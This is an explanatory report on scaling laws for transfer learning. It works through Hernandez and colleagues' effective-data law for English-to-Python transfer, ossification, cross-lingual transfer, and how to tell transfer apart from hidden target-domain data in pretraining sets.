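# Scaling laws for transfer: how much training in one domain counts as data for another, and whether this grows with model size

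## What are scaling laws, and what does it mean for training to transfer?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Researchers have fitted such laws to text, code, images and video, mostly by training and testing a model on the same kind of data. A scaling law for transfer applies when the training and test data are of different kinds, as when researchers train a model on English prose and measure how much this improves its predictions of Python code. Such laws, where they hold, would help predict what a model built for one field can do in others.

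### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The same method works on computer code or DNA once the sequence is split into tokens. At each position, the model uses its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion.

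Training runs the model over billions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss is the model's average prediction error, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An average loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 per cent. No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because the next word is not always predictable.

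Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a large and often general dataset. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a smaller dataset that is closer to the intended use. Training from scratch starts from random parameters instead. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches. Some models were pretrained on 24 billion characters of English text and then fine-tuned on Python, while others of the same sizes were trained from scratch on Python alone. Most of what researchers know about transfer comes from comparisons like this, because measuring what pretraining added requires a model trained without it.

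### The form of a scaling law

The most widely used scaling law for language models has this form:

L = L_inf + A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-b)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced this joint form in 2020, according to *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 language models and interpreted each term in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). L_inf is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is due to the unpredictability of the text. A·N^(-a) is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and B·D^(-b) is the penalty for a finite amount of training data. The exponents a and b set how quickly each penalty shrinks as N and D grow.

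Suppose that L_inf is 1.8, A is 500, B is 2,000 and both exponents are one third, so that each penalty is inversely proportional to the cube root of size or data. A model with 1 billion parameters then has a size penalty of 500 divided by 1,000, or 0.5. If it trains on 64 billion tokens, its data penalty is 2,000 divided by 4,000, also 0.5, and its loss is 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.8. Eight times as many tokens would halve the data penalty and bring the loss to 2.55. No amount of data would bring this model's loss below 2.3, because more data does not reduce the size penalty.

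The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation ("compute") between model size and training data. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute depends on N times D. The three models below require the same compute to train.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 512 billion | 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.05 |
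| 1 billion | 64 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.05 |

These numbers are rounded from a fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The rounding barely affects the shape of the curve, but it changes the best ratio of training tokens to parameters a lot, from about 20 in the unrounded fit to 64 in this example.

Researchers disagreed for some time about how best to split compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into size. With ten times the compute, the model should be about five and a half times larger and train on not quite twice as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should grow a little over threefold. They tested this by comparing Chinchilla,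 which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and the same compute budget. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60 per cent. Later work, which *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviews, traced the disagreement to how the two groups had counted compute, warmed up the learning rate and tuned the optimizer.

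The formula is a summary of measurements, and it has known faults. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why loss follows a power law at all, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says the two-variable formula generally fits poorly. One fault that matters for transfer is that the formula adds the two penalties, so it predicts that an extra billion tokens lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by exactly the same amount. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) estimated the interaction between size and data from hundreds of training runs and found that raising both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. The additive formula is accurate when size and data are roughly in balance, but its errors reach several per cent when they are far out of balance. Videau and colleagues added one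 exponent to link the two terms, which cut the average error on the largest held-out runs from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on their own grid of models, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on another group's.

A large model with very little data from the domain its developer cares about is one such unbalanced case. Pretraining on other data can help most here.

### Domains and transfer

In this report, a domain is a kind of training data with its own statistics, such as English text, Python code or DNA sequences. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice. Python and Java can count as two domains or as parts of a single domain, code, and this choice affects how impressive a transfer result looks. The target domain is the one on which researchers test a model, whether or not the model trained on it.

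Scaling laws hold separately in different domains, with similar exponents. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on GitHub code alone, the best model size grew with compute raised to the power 0.53. On C4, a collection of web text, the exponent was 0.50. So a developer can draw one curve for code and another for prose. Transfer is the effect of training in one domain on the loss in another, such as how training on prose changes the loss on code.

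Transfer is the improvement on a target domain that comes from training on a different domain. In the example above, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 8 billion tokens of Python would have a loss of 3.3 on Python. If the same model were pretrained on English, then trained on the same Python, and reached a loss of 2.8, the transfer would be 0.5. Without pretraining, the same gain would take 56 billion more tokens of Python. Transfer can also be negative. For example, Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining on English made their small models worse at Python when they had plenty of Python to train on.

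Kaplan and colleagues found early evidence that gains in one domain carry over to others. They trained models only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and tested them on books, English Wikipedia and a broader crawl of the web. As the models grew, the loss on each of these fell almost in parallel with the loss on the training domain, though it remained higher. All of these collections consist largely of prose, however, so the result doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to domains as remote as code or DNA.

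A specialist model is trained wholly or mainly on one domain. According to *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), it is standard practice to pretrain a model on general web data and then continue its training on code or mathematics. A specialist made this way can write passable English, but that ability came from its first stage of training, so it is not evidence of transfer from code. Measuring what the specialist data contributed requires either a model that was never trained on general text or a careful comparison with the model before it specialized.

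Spillover is transfer into a domain that the developer did not aim to improve. If a company trains a model on code so that it will write code, and the model also becomes better at legal reasoning, the gain in legal reasoning is spillover. If the company had added the code to improve the model's reasoning, the same gain would be intended transfer. The difference depends on the developer's plan, so it can't be detected by measuring the model alone.

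### Why transfer has a direction

Training on domain A may help with domain B more than training on B helps with A. Hernandez and colleagues point out that Python files contain English in their comments, documentation and function names, whereas a novel contains no Python. They therefore describe the closeness of two domains as "directed", meaning that the distance from English to Python need not equal the distance from Python to English. They measured only transfer to Python, so their experiments do not show how large the difference is.

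Experiments on languages give better evidence. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) compared a model trained on one language with a model trained on an equal mixture of that language and another, and counted the tokens the mixed model needed to reach the same loss. The mixed model needs exactly twice as many tokens if the second language contributes nothing, and fewer if it helps. Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, help each other almost equally, but the help becomes more lopsided as the distance between languages grows. English is among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, yet it loses the most efficiency when a model trains on many languages at once. Longpre and colleagues take this as a sign that English gains less from other languages than they gain from it. That inference is reasonable but indirect, since part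 of the loss comes from the vocabulary that all the languages must share.

The same unevenness appears within a single language. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026), a model learned one type of fact and then another. Learning the properties and uses of things made it substantially easier to learn what categories things belong to, and the size of such benefits depended heavily on the order. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) tests 28 pairs in mixtures of fine-tuning data for the extreme case, in which transfer helps in one direction and hurts in the other. Its statistical test assumes that transfer is symmetric and counts a pair as directional only if the measured difference is too large to be consistent with that assumption.

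Transfer between two domains can differ by direction, so a single similarity score cannot describe it. Each ordered pair needs its own measurement, which means 56 measurements for eight domains. Longpre and colleagues produced a full matrix for 38 languages, with 1,444 entries. They measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals.

### Why the question matters for narrow systems

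Proposals to build narrow AI systems instead of general ones assume that a model's abilities stay close to its training domain. A developer could then train one model for protein design and another for software, each strong in its own field and weak elsewhere. A regulator could judge each system by its field, and a developer could keep a dangerous ability out of a model by leaving the relevant data out of its training. If training transfers strongly to other domains, the assumption fails, and people may not notice, because they seldom test a protein model on tasks outside biology.

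Some evidence favours the proposals. Hernandez and colleagues found that Python data was far more useful to a Python model than data from other programming languages, and they advised training entirely on the domain of interest where possible. A developer who follows that advice builds a specialist for ordinary commercial reasons. The paper's main result is less favourable. When Python data was scarce, a model pretrained on English needed much less of it than a model trained from scratch to reach the same loss. A specialist could therefore perform poorly outside its field but still learn quickly there, so someone else could use a modest amount of fine-tuning to give it the ability its developer had left out. Testing the specialist without fine-tuning it would miss this.

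If transfer stays the same as models grow, tests on a small specialist give some evidence about a large one trained the same way, but if transfer grows with size, the small specialist may pass every test and the larger one fail. The developer would also want to know this before the training run, while they can still change the data or abandon the project.

Early work disagreed about whether transfer can be predicted in advance. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that transfer "scales predictably in terms of parameters, data, and compute", based on one target domain, Python. Two years later, Villalobos reviewed dozens of papers and found no simple universal law for transfer between arbitrary tasks. Results on one task predicted results on another reasonably well when the tasks were similar but poorly when they were very different, which is the case that matters most for how far a specialist's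 training spills over into other domains. The experiments therefore have to test whether transfer grows with model size and whether it can be predicted.

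## How much data in one domain is pretraining on another worth?

Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured transfer in units of data. They calculated how much more Python a model would have needed to predict Python equally well if it had never trained on English. The result is a number of characters, which a developer can weigh against the cost of collecting them. Transfer is harder to measure by loss because a little data lowers loss a lot early in training, while the same drop later can take billions of tokens. Equal improvements in two models may therefore be worth very different amounts of data.

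### The 2021 experiments

The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, in sizes spanning a factor of about 10,000. They trained one group from scratch, pretrained a second on English, and pretrained a third on an equal mixture of English and code in languages other than Python, chiefly C, Java, JavaScript and C++. They then fine-tuned both pretrained groups on Python in the same way. The English came from web pages, Wikipedia and books.

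The Python data was 22 billion characters from public GitHub repositories, of which the researchers kept 3 per cent for testing. They varied the amount of training data from about 100,000 tokens to billions of characters. They trained every model until it stopped improving, repeating data where that still helped, so the comparison measures how much a model could learn from a given amount of Python rather than how fast it learned.

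With a fixed amount of Python, the models trained from scratch improved with size only up to a point, after which their loss stayed flat because data had become the bottleneck. Pretrained models kept improving as they grew, but more slowly. So the value of pretraining depended on model size as well as the amount of Python, and the researchers looked for a formula that included both.

### Effective data transferred

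Their measure takes a few steps, which the researchers illustrated with a model of 40 million parameters. They pretrained it on English, fine-tuned it on 300,000 characters of Python and recorded its loss on held-out Python. They also trained models of the same size from scratch on increasing amounts of Python, which gave a curve of loss against data. On that curve they found the amount of Python at which a from-scratch model matched the fine-tuned one. This amount is the total effective data, D_E. Part of it is the Python that the fine-tuned model really did train on, D_F, and the remainder is the effective data transferred:

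D_T = D_E - D_F

For the 40-million-parameter model, the researchers estimated that D_T was about 1,000 times as large as D_F, or some 300 million characters. Pretraining on 24 billion characters of English therefore helped as much as training on 300 million characters of Python, a ratio of about 80 to 1. English is much less useful per character, but it is plentiful, and a developer who already has a pretrained model doesn't need to repeat the pretraining.

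Both models have the same number of parameters, so the measure excludes gains that come from size. It is negative when the fine-tuned model does worse than a from-scratch model trained on the same amount of Python. D_E is then smaller than D_F, and pretraining has the same effect as removing some of the Python data. The measure is least reliable where the from-scratch curve is almost flat, because a small error in the loss there greatly changes the estimate of D_E.

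### The fitted law

One formula described the measurements well:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

N is again the number of parameters, here excluding the vocabulary and position embeddings. D_F and D_T are measured in characters. The coefficients depend on the pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

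The formula applies only in the low-data regime, where a model has at most 10 per cent of D(N). D(N) is the amount of Python that a model of that size needs to reach 99 per cent of the performance that unlimited Python would give it. The researchers estimated D(N) roughly, by looking for the points where loss curves for smaller and larger datasets met. For fine-tuned models they accepted a looser match of 95 per cent, because those curves were noisier. Within the low-data regime, the formula held over a factor of about 10,000 in model size and 1,000 in fine-tuning data.

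The researchers found the formula by trying different plots. Plotting D_T alone gave noisy lines. The researchers then plotted the share of the total effective data that came from transfer, D_T/(D_F + D_T), on an axis that stretches out values near 0 and 1. For each amount of Python, the points fell on a straight line. The slopes were all about 0.38, so the researchers fixed the exponent at that value and fitted how the line's position changed with the amount of Python.

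The exponent β describes how transfer grows with model size. With β at 0.38, doubling the parameters raises D_T by 30 per cent, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by 2.4. The exponent α describes how transfer grows with the amount of fine-tuning data from the target domain. Ten times as much Python for fine-tuning multiplies D_T by about 1.5 after pretraining on English, but by only 1.25 after pretraining on the mixture.

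α determines how D_T depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. If α were 0, pretraining would be worth the same number of Python characters whether the model was then fine-tuned on one line of Python or a million. If α were 1, each character of Python used in fine-tuning would add a fixed number of characters to D_T. Hernandez and colleagues treated a small α as a sign that two domains are close, because a model can then use most of its earlier training with little data from the target domain. Their results fit this reading, since adding Java and C to the pretraining data halved α and raised k elevenfold.

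β did not change when code replaced half of the English. The researchers inferred that it depends only on the model's architecture and on the target domain, and they proposed that it measures how well the architecture generalizes on that target. Two cases cannot establish this. Both sets of models were transformers, both had Python as their target, and English made up at least half of the pretraining data in each. The coefficients also came without error bars, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two values of β could have been before the fit showed a difference. Whether β means that spillover grows as models do is a separate matter, since it describes models that go on to fine-tune on the target.

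### The data multiplier

Pretraining can also be expressed as a factor by which it multiplies the fine-tuning data. This factor is the total effective data divided by the real data:

(D_F + D_T) / D_F = 1 + D_T/D_F

In the low-data regime D_T is far larger than D_F, so the 1 hardly matters. Substituting the law for D_T leaves

multiplier ≈ k · N^β / (D_F)^(1-α)

Since α is well below 1, the multiplier shrinks as fine-tuning data grows. For a model pretrained on English, fine-tuning on ten times as much Python cuts the multiplier by a factor of 6.6. The effective data transferred still rises, but more slowly than the fine-tuning data.

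For the model of 40 million parameters, 40 million to the power 0.38 is about 774, and 300,000 to the power 0.18 is about 9.7. D_T is the product of these two numbers and 19,000, or about 142 million characters. That is roughly 475 times the 300,000 characters the model trained on.

That is about half the 1,000 that the researchers read off their graph for the same model. Rounding in the published coefficients explains little of the gap, since D_T would change by only about 20 per cent even if every coefficient were off in the same direction. The rest is probably because the 1,000 is a round figure from one pair of curves on logarithmic axes, whereas the formula was fitted to every model size and every amount of Python at once. The researchers also fitted the share of effective data that comes from transfer, and on that scale the two results are close, at 99.8 per cent from the formula and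 99.9 per cent from the graph. At any single point, the formula is best treated as accurate to within a factor of about two.

The table gives the ratio D_T/D_F that the formula predicts for this model as the supply of Python grows.

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | After English | After English and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 475 | 1,820 |
| 3 million | 72 | 227 |
| 30 million | 11 | 28 |
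| 300 million | 1.6 | 3.5 |

With 300,000 characters of Python, almost everything the model can do in Python comes from its pretraining. With 300 million, actual Python makes up more than a third of the effective data for a model pretrained on English, and the low-data approximation becomes less accurate. The benefit of pretraining on other programming languages also falls, from nearly fourfold to a little over twofold.

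The multiplier leaves out the computation used for pretraining. Without counting that computation, Hernandez and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small dataset reached a given loss with less computation than training from scratch, and that the advantage grew with model size. Fine-tuning also took two to five times fewer passes over the smallest dataset. With about 30 times more Python data, the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation was similar for both methods, although a fine-tuned model stayed close to it for much more of its training.

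### Trading parameters for data

Because N and D_F both appear in the law as powers, we can calculate how much extra fine-tuning data would match a larger model. Ten times the parameters multiply D_T by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Since D_T grows as D_F^0.18, getting the same increase from fine-tuning data alone takes about 130 times as much data (10^(0.38/0.18)). The researchers noted that β is about twice α and rounded this to a hundredfold increase.

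The worked example gives a similar answer. A model with 400 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python has about 342 million characters of effective data. A model with 40 million parameters and 30 million characters of Python has about 356 million, of which 326 million come from transfer.

The rate depends heavily on α. After pretraining on English and other code, the exponents alone imply that making the model ten times larger has the same effect as using about 9,000 times as much Python fine-tuning data. But this estimate assumes that the Python contributes much less than the transfer, which would not hold with that much Python. Counting the Python directly lowers the estimate to about 900 times for the 40-million-parameter model.

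These trades equate amounts of effective data, which gives equal loss only where both models are short of data. Otherwise the larger model also gains from its size. The researchers suggested using the relationship for an inexpensive test before collecting costly data, such as human judgements of written summaries. A developer can fine-tune on 1 per cent and 10 per cent of the existing data, then vary the model size with all of it, to see whether more data or a larger model would help more.

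### The extrapolation to GPT-3

Hernandez and colleagues also used the law to estimate how much Python data English pretraining is worth, before any fine-tuning, to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. With no fine-tuning data the formula gives zero transfer, which is plainly wrong, so they set D_F to a single character. Raising 175 billion to the power 0.38 gives about 18,700, and multiplying by 19,000 gives about 356 million characters. They reported 370 million, and rounding in the coefficients can explain the difference. By this estimate, a model of that size trained only on English would predict Python about as well as one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of it. A separate check indicated that most of this transfer did not come from stray Python in the English text.

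They then treated the examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data. Since 300^0.18 is 2.8, a prompt with 300 characters of Python would raise the effective data 2.8 times, to about a billion characters. They thought this might help explain why GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, when its prompt included worked examples. For a model pretrained on English and other code, the estimates were 4.1 billion characters and a factor of 1.7. They had expected the other languages to help more.

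The estimate extrapolates the law far beyond the data, by a factor of about 100 upward in model size and about 100,000 downward in fine-tuning data. Small errors in the exponents would matter little, since an error of 0.02 in α changes the result by about a quarter over that range of data. The larger risk is that the power law does not hold at all so far from the data. Learning from a prompt also differs from fine-tuning because it leaves the parameters unchanged, and the law has no term for the amount of pretraining, which for GPT-3 was far more than 24 billion characters. Hernandez and colleagues called the estimate speculative, and nothing else in their paper depends on it.

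### Ossification

Pretraining hurt small models with 1 million parameters once they were trained on more than about 100 million characters of Python. They never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the Python they should have needed to come close to their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, on the idea that pretraining sets the parameters so firmly that they adapt poorly to new data. The law cannot describe this effect, because its formula always gives a positive D_T and here D_T is negative.

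They did not test this interpretation. Pretraining might have been a bad starting point that better-tuned training could overcome, and large models might behave differently. The smaller models also got more pretraining for their size, because all the models pretrained on the same 24 billion characters of text, or about 6 billion tokens at four characters each. A model with 1 million parameters therefore trained on about 6,000 tokens per parameter in a single pass, while Hoffmann and colleagues later found that 20 or so was most efficient. The small models may have ossified because they were small or because they trained so long for their size.

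Later work suggests that pretraining for too long can make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3 per cent worse on a test of instruction-following than the one with 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far less training per parameter. In smaller models that they trained themselves, they found that random changes of a fixed size to the parameters did more damage after longer pretraining. Fine-tuning more gently limited the damage but could also limit what the model learned. These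 experiments compare longer with shorter pretraining, and a model harmed by extra pretraining can still beat one trained from scratch.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, more directly tested models' ability to learn. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which the rotation left out, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Early rounds helped, especially for the larger models, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently. The decline began after the first round for the two smallest models and after the seventh for the model with 83 million parameters, which by then had trained on 280 billion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. Larger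 models trained on more tokens before the decline began, but that number grew more slowly than model size, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect size to delay the problem without preventing it.

A comparison of released models gives weaker support for the same explanation. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued pretraining six models on newer web pages, then asked them about events after their original cutoff dates. Models with more original training tokens per parameter tended to gain less. However, there were only six models, they came from different developers, and the trend was consistent only after excluding one.

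Pretraining is not always harmful when target data is plentiful. OpenAI's Codex, a family of code models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on 159 gigabytes of Python. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), starting from a pretrained GPT-3 model gave no improvement over starting from scratch, though training converged faster. The 2021 law, extrapolated beyond the low-data regime, implies roughly the same result. For 12 billion parameters and about 159 billion characters, it puts the effective data transferred at 13 billion characters. That adds 8 per cent to the real Python, which would be hard to notice in the final loss.

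### How far the law extends

Hernandez and colleagues used Python as their only target domain, so they did not know whether a power law would hold for other pairs of domains. They argued that English and Python are different enough to be informative about distant domains in general, but also said that English and mathematics might be further apart. They used only transformers trained on next-token prediction, and did not study reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its outputs.

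Another weakness is that the researchers took their training settings from Kaplan and colleagues' work on English text and did not tune them for code or fine-tuning, apart from a few trials with other learning rates that brought no gain. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate finished its initial rise. Better settings might have changed the coefficients and kept some of the small models from ossifying.

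Outside the low-data regime, the fit broke down, most visibly for models pretrained on the mixture with code. The curves for large datasets nearly overlap there, so estimates of effective data become unstable. The researchers also hoped to predict loss by substituting D_T for the amount of data in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, but that law did not fit their from-scratch Python models well enough. The result therefore gives the worth of pretraining in characters, and a developer still needs a from-scratch curve to convert characters into loss.

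Later fits of the law gave different results. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to transformers pretrained on 2.3 million heart recordings and fine-tuned on six other diagnostic and prediction tasks. The exponent on fine-tuning data ranged from 0.42 to 2.59 and was largest for the tasks most like the pretraining task. This is the opposite of the 2021 reading, in which a small exponent marks a close pair of domains. An exponent above 1 also means that each extra fine-tuning recording is worth more than the last, whereas in the 2021 experiments the multiplier always fell. The exponent on model size was negative in all six tasks, but *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that the benefit of pretraining for models of particle collisions increased with model size. The exponents therefore cannot yet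 serve as a general scale of distance between domains.

Later work has reused the idea of effective data more than the fitted coefficients. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) used the idea to choose the proportions of instructions, mathematics and code in a fine-tuning set. It modelled the effective data transferred to one domain as a constant k times the amount of data from the other domains raised to a power α, instead of using the target's own data and the model's size. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the fitted exponents were 0.53 for instructions, 0.45 for mathematics and 0.52 for code. The chosen mixtures had losses on average only 0.66 per cent above the best that an exhaustive search found. The exponents are less trustworthy, because the fitting runs varied the target's own data but kept the amount of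 data from the other domains constant, so they could not separate k from α.

The 2021 design also kept the amount of pretraining fixed. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points this out and varies the number of pretraining steps instead of model size. *Code Llama* (2023), the paper on Meta's code model, allows a rough estimate of how much pretraining can be worth. A model with 7 billion parameters first trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly ordinary text, and then on 500 billion more, mostly code. An identical model trained only on the second dataset ended with a loss that the pretrained model had reached about halfway through that dataset, 240 billion tokens earlier. The earlier training was therefore worth roughly 240 billion tokens of the second dataset, and the gap was still widening.

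The 2021 law predicts about 5 billion tokens for a model of that size with that much code, roughly 50 times too few. Llama 2, the model Code Llama started from, was pretrained on about 300 times as much data as the 2021 models, and the formula doesn't include the amount of pretraining data. But not all of the 240 billion tokens come from transfer, because Llama 2's pretraining data already contained 80 billion tokens of code.

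## How can transfer be told apart from hidden overlap in the data?

Hidden overlap is target-domain material in the pretraining data that nobody has noticed. Web pages about programming quote code, code files contain English comments, and collections that developers call "English" include pages in dozens of other languages. Researchers can allow for the 80 billion tokens of code in Llama 2's pretraining data because its developers counted them, but usually nobody has counted such material. Even 0.1 per cent of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens. A model that has read a billion tokens of Python may owe its Python skill to them rather than to transfer, and a test of that skill alone can't show whether it does.

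### Other languages in "English" data

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages, after filtering out pages that were not in English. About 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly the length of ten or twenty novels. The researchers then gave GPT-2 a few pairs of English and French sentences in its prompt and asked it to translate another sentence. Any success is not transfer from English alone, because the model had read some French. But a model trained only on those 10 megabytes would probably have learned very little French, so the English probably helped too.

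Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, looked for the same problem in six collections used to train well-known English models. They ran an automatic language classifier over each line. Non-English text made up about 0.05 per cent of the tokens in English Wikipedia, 0.3 per cent in an open copy of WebText, and 1.5 per cent in a collection of news articles. The data for one model, RoBERTa, had about 222 million non-English tokens out of 28 billion. Albanian was the most common foreign language, with 42.5 million tokens, almost all from the news collection. C4, the web collection used to train the T5 model, still had an estimated 406 million non-English tokens, even though its makers had used a classifier to remove non-English pages.

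These models did better in languages that had more text in their training data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested how well the models' internal representations identified nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in about 50 languages. For the larger RoBERTa, the rank correlation between accuracy and the amount of training text in that language was 0.67. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.30. For T5, the correlation with training text was only 0.13, partly because its vocabulary lacked many non-Latin characters.

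The counts of non-English text are estimates. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 lines classified as non-English from each collection and found that 55 of those from a collection of stories were in English, compared with 3 from C4. An amount of foreign text below 1 per cent is within the classifier's error. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that keeping a model strictly to one language is close to impossible at this scale.

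### The 0.3 per cent test

Hernandez and colleagues faced this problem in their 2021 study of transfer from English to Python. After training only on the English dataset, their larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 per cent of that dataset. The dataset had 24 billion characters of web text, so it was worth about 72 million characters of Python. But if 0.3 per cent of the web text was Python, the models could have learned all of this from the Python itself, with no transfer from English.

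The researchers added 0.3 per cent Python to the pretraining text and pretrained again, rather than searching the text for Python already there. They reasoned that if the original skill came from stray Python, this would double both the amount of Python and the effective data. The effective data instead rose 4.5-fold, to about 324 million characters, so they concluded that most of the original skill was transfer from English.

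A factor of 2 does not point to stray Python. Suppose the original 72 million characters of effective data were partly stray Python, S, and partly transfer from English, T. If gains add, then adding 72 million characters gives S + T + 72 million, which is double the original total whatever the split, even if S is zero. The observed factor of 4.5 therefore rules out simple addition, and the text must have made the added Python more useful. Effective data rose by 252 million characters for 72 million added, so each added character counted as about 3.5 characters would for a model trained from scratch.

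The table compares several scenarios that fit the starting point, in millions of characters.

| Scenario | Stray Python in the text | Effective data before | Effective data after adding 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stray Python, and English adds nothing | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Half stray Python, half transfer, and gains add | 36 | 72 | 144 |
| All transfer, and gains add | 0 | 72 | 144 |
| All transfer, and English makes added Python worth 3.5 times as much | 0 | 72 | 324 |
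| No skill without stray Python, and English makes all Python worth 3.5 times as much | 21 | 72 | 324 |

The last two scenarios fit the experiment equally well, although in one the text contains no Python and in the other removing the stray Python would remove the entire skill. Adding other amounts of Python would not easily tell them apart. If effective data rises in a straight line, more measurements would confirm the factor of 3.5 but would not show how much of the starting 72 million comes from transfer and how much from stray Python.

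The experiment supports the researchers' conclusion if we add an assumption they did not state. In their fine-tuning experiments, each further character of Python was worth less than the one before. If the same holds when Python is mixed into pretraining, the stray Python characters were worth at least 3.5 each, so there were at most 21 million of them, or 0.09 per cent of the text. English then supplied at least 70 per cent of the effective data, either directly or by making the stray Python more useful. But web pages mostly quote Python in fragments. If a fragment is worth less than the same number of characters from a complete GitHub file, there could have been more than 21 million stray characters.

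### English inside code

The target data can also contain text from the source domain. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the loss over all the tokens in a Python file, including the English in its comments and function names. Some of the transfer they measured from English to Python may therefore be improvement at predicting English.

Suppose a fifth of the tokens in a Python file are English, and pretraining lowers the loss on those tokens by 1 but leaves the loss on the code unchanged. The average loss falls by 0.2, which the effective-data method would count as a lot of extra Python data. Scoring comments and code separately would remove this error, but Hernandez and colleagues reported only the combined average. Adding Python to the pretraining data, as in the 0.3 per cent test, cannot detect this error because the English is in the test files.

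The "non-Python code" in their other pretraining mixture has a similar problem. Markdown files made up 4.4 per cent of it. Programmers use Markdown mainly for documentation, which is largely English prose and may quote Python code. The 0.3 per cent test covered only the models pretrained on English text, so the study does not rule out stray Python in the mixture.

### What other tests can rule out

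Researchers have several other ways to separate transfer from overlap, and they fail in different places.

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add a known amount of target data | That gains from the two domains simply add | How much target data was already there |
| Filter the target domain out | Most of the overlap as the cause | The effect of whatever the filter missed |
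| Test on data published after training ended | That the model memorized the test | Earlier material from the same domain |
| Test on invented worlds | That the model already knew the facts | Familiarity with the language and style |
| Count the overlap | That the model never met the domain | Whether the overlap caused the skill |

Testing on data published after a model's training cutoff, as some researchers do with new web pages, is good at ruling out memorized answers but weak against hidden overlap between domains. A Python file written after the cutoff is new to the model, but the model may still have been trained on 72 million characters of older Python. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, checked that none of their test sentences appeared in their training data. This check has the same limit, because it covers only those sentences, not the domain they come from.

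Invented worlds guard against overlap more strongly, because nobody could have published their facts before. A fictional encyclopedia, for instance, can describe countries and people that do not exist, so a model can only learn about them from the new articles. But the articles still use English grammar and the layout of an encyclopedia, which the model has seen many times. The design can therefore test whether a model learns new facts, but not whether training on English transfers to a domain with unfamiliar statistics.

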